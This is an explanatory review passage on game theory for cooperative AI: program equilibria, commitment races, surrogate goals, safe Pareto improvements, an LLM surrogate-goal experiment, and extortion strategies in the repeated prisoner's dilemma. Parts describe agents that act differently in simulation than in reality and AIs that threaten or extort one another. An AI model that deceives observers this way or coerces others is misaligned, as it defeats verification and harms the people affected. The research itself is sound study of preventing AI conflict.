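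Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Running the other program is easier, but if two programs each start by simulating the other, neither will finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one of them cooperates outright, and every program up the chain then copies that move. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. A player that always defects against this program gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, whereas cooperating would get it 3. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then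 copies the opponent's last move.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which limits how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without a shared sequence, simulation can't sustain every outcome that exact matching can.

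All of these programs need reliable information about each other. A program that can tell a simulation from the real game could cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality. Duclaux and colleagues analyse a general version of this problem, in which each program gets only partial information about its opponent. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. Then, if players don't randomise over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, so cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma disappears. A 2019 research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, describes a more basic problem. If two robots play by pressing buttons, a robot's code may output "cooperate" while its hand presses the button for "defect".

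### The same devices support lopsided deals

Tennenholtz also proved, much more generally, that a program equilibrium of a two-player game can produce any outcome that the players can reach by randomising independently and that gives each at least its security level. Both players submit the same program, which specifies each player's part in the outcome and the harshest punishment for each player. If the texts match, the programs carry out the agreed parts, but if one player submits a different program, the other's program punishes that player.

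The agreed parts can be unfair. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit a program under which Column always cooperates and Row cooperates only 40% of the time. Row then averages 4.2 and Column 1.2, for a joint payoff of 5.4, compared with 6 under full cooperation. Column still has no reason to switch, because any other program would trigger defection and leave it with at most 1.

Randomising gives a player some protection here that it didn't have in the previous section, where Column saw Row's move before replying and could hold Row to 1. In a program game, Row's program can flip a fair coin to choose between top and bottom. Column's program can read Row's program but can't see how the coin will land, so Row can guarantee itself an average of 1.5, which limits Column to 2.5 instead of 3.

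Kalai and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that need a shared lottery. In their example, two firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both enter, each gets 1, and if neither does, both get 0. Each firm can guarantee itself 1 by entering. If the firms randomise independently with the same probability, they average at most about 2.8 each, because they sometimes both enter or both stay out. If they could toss a coin to decide which one enters, each would average 5.

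In the device that Kalai and colleagues propose, each player submits a lottery over outcomes, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the two lotteries match, the device adds the numbers, drops any whole part and uses the result to draw the outcome, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is uniformly random as long as either number is, so neither player can tilt the draw. If the lotteries differ, the device plays the fallback moves, which the players choose as punishments. Players can also decline to commit and play the original game.

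Kalai and colleagues prove that equilibria of this one game can produce every feasible payoff that gives both players at least their security level. This is a folk theorem, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. They take it to mean that the potential of voluntary commitments is "essentially unlimited". The equilibria include very unequal deals. A lottery that lets Row enter 85% of the time gives Row 8.5 and Column 1.5, and it is also an equilibrium, with the same joint payoff of 10 as the fair coin.

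The theorem doesn't specify which lottery the players should submit. If Row submits the 85% lottery and Column submits the fair coin, the device falls back on the punishments, both firms enter, and the joint payoff drops to 2. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction needs substantial coordination to do better than this.

The lottery also requires each player to choose its number without seeing the other's. Kalai and colleagues suggest using cryptography to ensure this. To commit to a secret bit, a player publishes a large number that is the product of two large primes if the bit is 0 and of three if it is 1. Counting the factors of such a number is believed to be very hard, so the bit stays secret until the player reveals the factors. The player can't change the bit after publishing the number. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) reports that cryptographic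 commitment devices already coordinate trading programs, with millions to billions of dollars at stake. But these devices have security problems too. For example, whoever decides the order of transactions on a blockchain can profit by rearranging them.

### Secrets that cause conflict

The players in these games know each other's payoffs, but private information is one of the standard explanations of why rational opponents fight. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses an example of two countries disputing a territory. With illustrative numbers, the territory is worth 10, and a war would reduce each country's payoff by 1. Country 2 wins a war 80% of the time if its army is strong and 20% of the time if it is weak, so its expected payoff from war is 7 if it is strong and 1 if it is weak. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2 is strong,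 but thinks there is a 25% chance that it is.

If Country 1 offers 7, Country 2 always accepts and Country 1 keeps 3. If Country 1 offers just over 1, a weak Country 2 accepts and Country 1 keeps almost 9, while a strong Country 2 goes to war and Country 1 ends up with 1 on average. The low offer is worth about 7 to Country 1, so Country 1 makes it. A quarter of the time, this leads to a war that destroys 2 of the 10 units.

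A strong Country 2 could try to prevent the war by letting inspectors see its army. But the inspectors would also learn where its defences are weakest, and Country 1 could use this for a sneak attack. Disclosure would also gain Country 2 little, because once Country 1 knew that Country 2 was strong, it would offer only slightly more than the 7 that Country 2 expects from war.

Di Giovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure part of a conditional commitment. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if Country 1 has bound itself not to attack the weak point and to offer 8 if Country 2's army turns out to be strong. Nothing changes if Country 2 is weak, but if it is strong, it gets 8 instead of 7 and Country 1 gets 2 instead of 1.

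Without verified disclosure, an agreement works only if no player would gain by lying about its private information, which rules out many good agreements. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that conditional disclosure removes this restriction. Any feasible outcome can then be an equilibrium if each player, whatever its private information, expects at least the payoff that the others could hold it to by sharing their private information with each other but not with it. They also show how to approximate these equilibria with programs that simulate each other, so the code doesn't have to match exactly. But the players still have to settle on one of the many agreements the theorem allows.

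### Races to commit

Agents that can make credible commitments can also lock in incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, makes this point in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains why agents might commit too early. An agent that cares only about consequences will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. An agent can lose this race even before the other commits, by predicting the other's commitment and adapting to it.

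Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One considers any demand above the Nash bargaining solution to be bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard definitions of a fair split. The first maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the second gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could get. If two AIs, Alice and Bob, divide 10 units but Bob can use at most 5, the Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice 6⅔ and Bob 3⅓, two thirds of the most each could get. If each commits to the principle that favours it, Alice demands 6⅔, Bob demands 5, and each sees the other as a bully.

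Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent might make such a foolish commitment, because the pressure to commit early acts before the agent has had time to think the matter through. Destructive fights are fairly rare among people, but they may not be as rare among AIs. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might only need to edit its code. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against and may care less about their reputation.

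*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could avoid being influenced by another agent by not simulating it until after making its own commitment. Its author found a potentially fatal flaw within days, and now defends only a weaker claim, that a suitable rule could keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster. A reader's comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a rule of this kind. Suppose two agents divide 10 units and each commits to taking 5.1. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 4.9, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own share falls short of 5.1. They end up with 4.7 each, so the clash destroys 0.6 units in total, whereas a fight would destroy all 10. But a less destructive clash gives each side less reason to avoid one.

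### A demand game

A simple game shows how the size of the demands affects the risk of conflict. Two agents divide 10 units, and each commits to a high or a low demand without seeing the other's choice. The high and low demands add up to 10, so if one agent demands high and the other low, both get what they asked for. If both demand low, they split the units equally. If both demand high, they end up in conflict and get nothing.

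Suppose the demands are 6 and 4, and let *q* be the probability that the other agent demands high. A high demand is worth 6(1 − *q*) on average. A low demand is worth 4*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − *q*. The two are equal when *q* is 0.2, so if both agents demand high 20% of the time, neither can gain by changing its own behaviour. This is the game's symmetric mixed equilibrium. For demands of 8 and 2, the same calculation gives 8(1 − *q*) = 5 − 3*q*, so *q* is 0.6.

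| Demands | Each demands high | Chance of conflict | Payoff to each | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 8 or 2 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 | 6.4 |

In general, if the demands are 5 + *d* and 5 − *d*, each agent demands high with probability *d*/5, so the chance of conflict is (*d*/5)². A larger gap means an agent gets more by demanding high when the other demands low, and less by demanding low when the other demands high. As *d* approaches 5, the chance of conflict approaches 1.

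The game also has two equilibria without randomising, in which one agent demands high and the other low. Nothing is lost in either, but each agent prefers the one in which it gets more. An agent that could commit first and show the other its commitment would pick that one, as in the previous section, but danger arises when both agents try to do this at once.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda models clashing commitments similarly, as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. It suggests using the payoffs in the mixed equilibrium as a baseline. Each agent could then commit to fight only if the other refused a particular split that gave both more than this baseline. With demands of 6 and 4, the baseline is 4.8 each, so each agent would have to get between 4.8 and 5.2. With demands of 8 and 2, anything between 3.2 and 6.8 would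 work. So when conflict is more likely, there are more splits that both agents would prefer to the original game, but also more room to disagree about which one to choose. According to the agenda, the proposal fails if the agents use different bargaining solutions or estimate the payoffs differently.

### Why not look before committing?

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) helps explain why agents that can read each other's programs might still clash. In the model, two agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Their interaction has two phases, separated by a time *T*, the first moment when both know which single program each has committed to. After *T*, the programs bargain. They exchange demands and state what they will do if bargaining fails, such as walking away or fighting. They then either agree on a split or lock in incompatible demands.

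Before *T*, each agent can take three kinds of action:

- It can commit, either to a complete program or only to some constraint on the program it will later choose. Alice might bind herself never to accept less than half while leaving everything else open, or hand her later decisions to a successor with a particular decision theory.
- It can open or close an information channel, such as a trusted server that shows whether the other agent has made a commitment.
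- It can prepare, for example by thinking more or by developing better ways to commit.

Partial commitments let an agent protect itself somewhat before it knows enough to commit to a whole program. An agent can also protect itself by closing the channel through which it would learn of the other's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it credibly. Bob could lock in a high demand first, but this helps him only if Alice finds out and adapts. If Bob knows she has closed her channel, he has less reason to try. The tactic is risky because Bob may close his channel too, and then neither sees what the other is locking in.

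In a follow-up essay, *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni asks why Alice and Bob might clash even if their commitments are fully credible and they have no relevant secrets. Bob could avoid a clash by looking at Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice's program may demand more from anyone who looks first, since looking suggests a willingness to adapt. In the demand game with 8 and 2, Bob would then get 2. If he demands 8 without looking, he expects more than 2 as long as the chance that Alice also demands 8 is below three quarters. With demands of 6 and 4, demanding 6 without looking is better only if the chance that Alice also demands 6 is below one third, so looking is more attractive when the gap between the demands is smaller.

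Bob could also commit, without looking, to a program that lowers its demand whenever it would clash with Alice's. This has the same weakness, because Alice's program can check whether Bob's yields and demand 8 if it does. Bob may therefore prefer a program that doesn't yield, and Alice can reason the same way about him.

Alice and Bob might also reason so similarly, like the copies in the first section, that both settle on the same moderate demand. DiGiovanni doubts that this would happen reliably, because two agents with the same decision theory may still model the situation differently, rely on different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

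### Should we expect an equilibrium?

The 4% and 36% in the demand game depend on the assumption that the agents play a Nash equilibrium, which is the usual assumption in the field. For example, *AI Mediators* (2025) models a game in which people choose AI agents to represent them, and takes Nash equilibrium as the natural solution if those people are rational and self-interested. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggested in 2023 that game-theoretic rationality may describe advanced computer agents better than it describes humans.

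DiGiovanni now argues against assuming that AI agents will reach an equilibrium when they bargain. In practice, we can expect them to reach one only if each has a fairly accurate idea of what the others will do. But an agent can have a reason not to find out what another will do before it commits, because finding out may get it a worse deal. DiGiovanni says the standard justifications for assuming equilibrium don't explicitly account for this incentive.

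Defenders of the assumption can answer that agents will learn to predict each other from experience. Formal results support this, including a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer on rational learning in repeated games. DiGiovanni responds that Alice's evidence about Bob may come from situations with much lower stakes, and that Bob's own expectations may have changed since then. This seems a serious problem for commitments that an agent makes once and can't undo, because the agent gets no chance to learn from a mistake.

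Another defence is that rational agents can predict each other by asking what they would do themselves. DiGiovanni thinks agents are more likely to fall into several clusters, with accurate predictions only within each cluster. DiGiovanni also notes that people often depart from equilibrium even in simple games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the second refuses. Theory that rules out non-credible threats predicts that the second player will accept almost any offer, but people typically refuse unfair ones.

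DiGiovanni proposes to start instead from what each agent might believe about the other, which can lead to very different outcomes in the demand game. Suppose each agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will demand high. With demands of 8 and 2, a high demand is worth 4 on average and a low one 3.5, so both demand high and conflict is certain. With demands of 6 and 4, a high demand is worth 3 and a low one 4.5, so both demand low and there is no conflict. In both cases, the agents reason correctly from inaccurate beliefs. The equilibrium figures are therefore better read as a benchmark for agents with accurate beliefs than as a forecast. Larger demands make conflict more likely whether agents have accurate beliefs or the 50% belief used here.

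Equilibrium is still useful for checking whether an arrangement would be stable once everyone knew about it, which is how Tennenholtz, and Kalai and colleagues, use it, but it doesn't show whether agents would ever reach that arrangement. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies this second question for agents that learn by gradually adjusting a number. Each agent's probability of cooperating rises with its own number and, to a degree set by a coupling γ, with the other agent's number. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 3/7 for γ. If both agents start out cooperating about half the time, selfish learning initially pushes them towards cooperation if γ is above this threshold and towards defection if it is below. When the agents could also learn the coupling, using a small neural network, those that started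 with none didn't reliably discover cooperation, even though the network could represent it.

The disagreement about equilibrium also affects the advice never to give in to threats. The argument for this advice is that no rational agent would commit to threatening someone who is certain to refuse. One reply, in a discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, is that the threatener may have expected a different policy when it committed. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues more generally that a conflict that harms everyone can still have seemed worth risking beforehand.

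## Surrogate goals that redirect threats

A target that refuses a threat may suffer badly if the threatener carries it out. A surrogate goal reduces this harm without changing how often the target gives in. The target's owner makes its agent care about a harmless event exactly as much as about a real harm, so that others can threaten the harmless event instead. The agent may still give in and hand something over, but if it refuses and the threatener causes the harmless event, the owner loses nothing.

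According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea. The name comes from Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). In Baumann's example, Bob might threaten to kill Alice unless she pays him, so Alice comes to care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. If Bob knows this, he can threaten to make the sphere instead. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the new goal doesn't otherwise affect what Alice does. People can't easily change what they care about in this way, but developers may be able to do it for an AI system.

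### What changes and what stays the same

Suppose a threatener demands an asset worth 100 from a firm represented by an AI agent. If the agent refuses, the threatener spends 100 on a negative advertising campaign that costs the firm 300. The agent gives in 80% of the time and refuses the other 20%, perhaps because it takes the threat for a bluff.

The firm's expected loss is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 300 = 140, and the threatener's expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. Now the firm makes its agent treat the threatener burning 100 of the threatener's own money as a loss of 300 to the firm. The threatener threatens to burn the money, and the agent again gives in 80% of the time.

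| | Threat to run the campaign | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's expected loss | 140 | 80 |
| Threatener's expected gain | 60 | 60 |
| Expected fall in joint payoff | 80 | 20 |

The remaining 20 is the money that the threatener burns one time in five.

The scheme works only if the agent gives in to the new threat 80% of the time, as it did to the old one. If it gave in only 70% of the time, the threatener would expect 40 from the new threat and would go back to threatening the campaign. If it gave in 90% of the time, the threatener would expect 80 and would gain more from extortion than before. Baumann therefore wants surrogate goals to be threatener-neutral, meaning they make threats neither more nor less attractive.

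Once the threatener has switched to burning money, the firm would do best if its agent refused every time. But a threatener that foresaw this wouldn't switch, so the agent has to respond as if the harm were real.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed a general theory of such arrangements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. If only one country has an army, it invades and gets a payoff of 5, while the other gets −5. Each country is therefore better off arming, whatever the other does. If both arm or neither does, the payoffs depend on who demands the desert.

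| Who demands the desert | Both armed | Neither armed | Neither armed, as the commissions must value it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

By default, both commissions arm, and there is a war if both demand the desert. The parliaments can instead forbid armies and tell their commissions to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same decisions. But if both demand the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Each parliament must make its instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise one country could arm and invade. They could do this with programs like those in the previous section.

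In the game's symmetric mixed equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the countries go to war one time in 16. The new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments don't need to know these probabilities, because the change makes neither country worse off, however the commissions play.

To define this formally, let Γ be the original game and Π(Γ) the outcome the agents reach when they play it, which may be impossible to predict. Let *u*ᵢ be the payoff of player *i* according to its own values, which may differ from the values it gives its agent. A new game Γ′ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, with certainty and for every player *i*,

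*u*ᵢ(Π(Γ′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(Γ)).

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the agents to show that a game meets this condition. First, agents never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other agents do, and removing such actions doesn't affect their other choices. Second, once those actions are removed, agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs. The second assumption is more debatable, because names and context can influence which option people choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game.

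Under these assumptions, they prove that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, even with two players, so no known method is fast for every large game. The hard part is matching each action the agents might play with a replacement so that no combination of replacements makes anyone worse off. If only a few actions survive the deletions, a computer can try every possible matching.

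The problem becomes easy if the agents can first choose between meaningless tokens and then carry out the joint plan the players have assigned to that pair of tokens. A strict improvement then exists whenever the agents might reach an outcome that some joint plan could improve on for one player without hurting another. But insisting on safety can rule out attractive deals. Suppose the agents would reach payoffs of (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half, and the players could instead agree on 3 each. The agreement would raise each player's average payoff from 2 to 3, but it isn't safe, because one player would have got 4 without it.

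The desert agreement requires both countries to change their instructions, whereas only the target has to adopt a surrogate goal. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an improvement unilateral when only one side has to change its instructions. In their example, two robots share a resource and would also do better to work on the same project, but their owners prefer different projects. Robot 1 gains by stealing the resource whatever Robot 2 does, so Robot 2 guards it, which slows both of them down. Robot 1's owner can forbid stealing and make Robot 1 value each combination of projects as it would if Robot 2 were guarding the resource. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard it, the robots choose projects as before, and each owner's payoff rises by at least 1 in every case.

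Some improvements don't require artificial values. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Both players get −9 if neither swerves and 3 if both do. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. Player 2 can also concede, which gives 8 to Player 1 and nothing to Player 2, so Player 2 would never choose it. But the total of 8 is higher than in any other outcome. If the players agree to use this option and share the proceeds, they can create a token game in which every payoff is 2.5 plus half the original.

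Each player then loses 2 instead of 9 in a crash, and no outcome is worse for anyone. The players' real payoffs keep the same proportions, so each has the same reasons as before for swerving or not. Keeping those proportions also means that a crash must still harm the players. In the desert game, by contrast, the agents are instructed to treat the clash as being as bad as war, so the clash itself can be harmless.

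Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the tokens chosen. Safe Pareto improvements then exist in almost every game whose joint payoff can vary. In their experiments on randomly generated games, payments between players made improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did.

### A test with language models

A language model may respond differently to a harmless threat than to a real one, even if its owner wants it to treat them the same. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, published in April 2026, is the first experimental work on this problem. The researchers tried to make models respond to a threatener burning its own money as they would to a real threat.

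GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which people then checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In one version the company threatens to spread damaging rumours, and in another it threatens to burn as much money as spreading them would cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore. The model could only give in or refuse.

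The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** A single prompt explains surrogate goals and instructs the model to treat $1,000 burned like $1,000 spent on harming its user.
- **Fine-tuning.** The model receives further training on threats to burn money, paired with suitable answers. In the simplest version, these are the model's own answers to the matching real threats.
- **Three-step scaffolding.** A program calls the model three times, each time with a fresh context. The model first checks for a threat to burn money, then rewrites any such threat as a real one, and finally responds to the rewritten version. In the last step, it sees neither the original threat nor any mention of surrogate goals.
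- **Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator.** This is the same procedure, but the model that rewrites the threats has had extra training for the task.

To score a method, the researchers estimated how often the original model gave in to the real threat in each scenario and how often the modified model gave in to the threat to burn money. They squared the difference between the two rates and averaged the result over the scenarios. They asked each question only 20 times, so chance alone could produce a difference. For example, two identical models that each give in half the time would have an average squared difference of 0.025. They therefore subtracted an estimate of this sampling error, so scores can fall slightly below zero. A true score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

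Fine-tuning gave the closest match, scaffolding was nearly as close, and prompting did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so scaffolding gave usable answers in only 55 of its 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and scaffolding left the responses to real threats almost unchanged, while prompting altered them.

A surrogate goal shouldn't make an agent protect banknotes when nobody is threatening it. The researchers tested this with 1,216 further scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning. The approximate average change in behaviour was:

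| Method | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding | 1 to 5 |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | slightly over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | 9 |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | over 10 |

On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus much worse, mostly because the model refused to answer more often, but had no such effect on GPT-4. Overall, the researchers favour scaffolding, which matched the real responses almost as well as fine-tuning and had fewer side effects.

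The models were all at least two years old when the paper appeared and are now several generations behind. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions date from November 2023, and Claude 3 Opus from March 2024. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. Newer models may follow long instructions more reliably, which could narrow the gap between prompting and the other methods.

The responses that the methods had to match were also partly artificial. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones, so the researchers wrote detailed instructions about which threats to take seriously. The scenarios also fixed every threat in advance, and therefore the experiment didn't test whether a threatener would choose to burn money.

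### Getting the threatener to switch

If the agent responds identically to both threats and both cost the threatener the same, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The agent could provide a reason by giving in slightly less often to real threats, but the firm would then suffer more real harm from any threateners who may not know about the surrogate goal or may ignore it. If the agent gave in to the campaign threat 75% of the time instead of 80%, the firm's expected loss from that threat would rise from 140 to 150.

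The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda suggests making the harmless threat slightly cheaper to carry out instead. The agent could respond to a threat to burn 99 as it would to a threat of a campaign that costs the threatener 100. The threatener would then expect 60.2 from threatening to burn money and 60 from threatening the campaign.

A larger discount can compensate a threatener that isn't sure the surrogate goal is genuine. If the threatener thinks the agent will give in to the harmless threat only 77% of the time, it will prefer that threat if carrying it out costs less than about 74. The firm has to limit the discount, though, because cheaper threats make extortion more attractive to everyone else.

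If the threatener doesn't believe in the surrogate goal, it threatens the real one. Baumann points out that this is no worse than having no surrogate goal, since the agent still responds to real threats the same way. But an agent that already has a surrogate goal may want to hide it, because others could use it for extortion. It is therefore easier to announce a surrogate goal before adopting it. Developers could also build the goal in from the start, and a threatener might be able to check for it by running a faithful simulation of the agent.

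A threatener could also threaten the real and surrogate goals at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as one where a larger sphere is worse. The threatener can then increase the pressure by threatening a larger sphere, without threatening the real goal.

### Whether cheaper refusals lead to more threats

The surrogate goal reduces the firm's expected loss per threat from 140 to 80, but this advantage disappears if the number of threats rises by 75% or more. Baumann warns that a surrogate goal could make threats more attractive, for example because making a platinum sphere is legal and killing someone is not. If the surrogate goal is threatener-neutral, threateners gain no more from threats than before, so they have no new incentive to make them.

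The firm might also choose a tougher agent, since refusals now do it no real harm. If the agent gave in only half the time, the firm's expected loss would fall to 50 and the threatener's expected gain to zero. A threatener that expected this would have no reason to cooperate with the scheme.

The agenda considers two conditions that could reassure the other side. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side joins the scheme. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands as if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. An agent that demands 60% either way meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would stay out. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

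One way to meet both conditions may be to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining decisions, and then leave those decisions to the modified agent. From that agent's point of view, a refusal can still lead to a loss of 300, so it has no reason to become tougher.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead describes programs that bargain as before but try to renegotiate if their demands clash. They might agree, for example, to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. According to the agenda, the paper shows that each agent would choose to take part under certain assumptions. One is that agents don't expect those who stay out to bargain harder against those who join.

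### Surrogates that don't match

How much a threatener loses by carrying out a threat can vary between threateners and over time. For example, better mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a harder case, in which only the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, including the damage to its reputation.

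Two variations on the advertising example show how this can go wrong. Suppose the campaign would also damage the threatener's reputation by 400, so that carrying out the threat would cost it 500 in all. It would expect to lose 20 by threatening the campaign, so without the surrogate goal it would make no threat. But it would expect to gain 60 by threatening to burn money, so the surrogate goal creates a threat. Suppose instead that the campaign would bring the threatener 60 in new business, reducing its net cost to 40. It would then expect to gain 72 by threatening the campaign, so it has no reason to switch to threatening to burn money. The firm may not be able to tell these threateners apart.

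Baumann's remedy is to choose a surrogate whose cost rises and falls with that of the real threat. Burning money does this to some extent, because the agent can estimate how much harm the threatener would have done with the same sum. But that estimate may be wrong, and Baumann can only hope that the scheme tolerates small errors.

The match becomes harder to define with more parties or more possible responses. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to create her sphere puts pressure only on her. A firm facing a negative campaign could run a positive one in response, but it has no equivalent response to burned money.

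### The alternative of never giving in

The firm could instead commit its agent to refuse every threat. If this deters the threatener, the firm loses nothing, which is better than the expected loss of 80 with a surrogate goal. If the threatener makes a threat anyway and carries it out, the firm loses 300 and the threatener loses 100. Refusing is therefore better for the firm only if the chance of this happening is below 80/300, or about 27%.

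Refusing also removes the threatener's expected gain of 60. Baumann argues that threateners might therefore punish agents for adopting such policies, and that the punishment would target what those agents really value. A surrogate goal gives threateners no reason to punish the agent, because they gain as much as before. The firm also doesn't need to judge how likely a threat is or who has the stronger bargaining position.

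However, extortion still benefits the threatener. The firm still hands over its asset 80% of the time, which may make the threatener more powerful. Baumann accepts that surrogate goals don't solve this part of the problem. The agenda also describes a gap in the theory that Oesterheld identified. Showing that a surrogate goal improves on an agent's default way of bargaining doesn't show that it is better than every other policy, including refusing all threats.

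An agent can combine a surrogate goal with a policy of refusing all threats. An agent that refuses every threat automatically treats real and harmless ones alike. A threatener that goes ahead anyway may then burn its money, and the firm loses nothing instead of 300. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for the later policy of refusal also falls on the surrogate. But a threatener that expects this policy may have little reason to accept the surrogate goal.

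## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

An agent that repeatedly meets the same partner can extort it without stating a demand. It can do this by responding to the partner's moves so that the partner does best by fully cooperating, while the agent keeps most of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012) discovered this possibility in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They proved that a player who remembers only the last round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does.

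The existence of extortionate strategies came as a surprise because researchers had mostly used the repeated game to explain how cooperation arises. They already knew that tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, gives both players the same long-run payoff, so it was easy to assume that any simple strategy tying the two payoffs together would be just as fair.

Row and Column repeat the prisoner's dilemma from the first section indefinitely. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player cares about its average payoff per round.

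### How Row fixes the ratio

Row's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. Call a player's payoff above the 1 from mutual defection its surplus, and suppose Row wants its own surplus to be three times Column's. If *r* and *c* are the long-run average payoffs of Row and Column, the condition is

*r* − 1 = 3(*c* − 1).

Row can start from the rule "repeat your last move", under which it cooperates with probability 1 after cooperating and 0 after defecting. After each round, Row subtracts three times Column's surplus from its own, divides the result by 26, and adds this to the probability the rule gives.

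| Last round | Row's surplus − 3 × Column's | Divided by 26 | Row cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | −2/13 | 1 − 2/13 = 11/13 |
| Only Row cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | −1/2 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Only Column cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with repeating its last move, Row is less likely to cooperate if Column has earned too much for the ratio, and more likely to cooperate if Row has. Dividing by 26 only affects how quickly Row reacts, and any divisor that is at least 13 keeps all four probabilities between 0 and 1.

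*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that such a strategy works. Each adjustment in the table is the expected change in Row's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling. Each change is 1/26 of the difference between Row's surplus and three times Column's, so Row's average surplus must be three times Column's, however Column plays.

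In general, Row can choose any extortion factor χ above 1 and enforce *r* − 1 = χ(*c* − 1).

### The determinant argument

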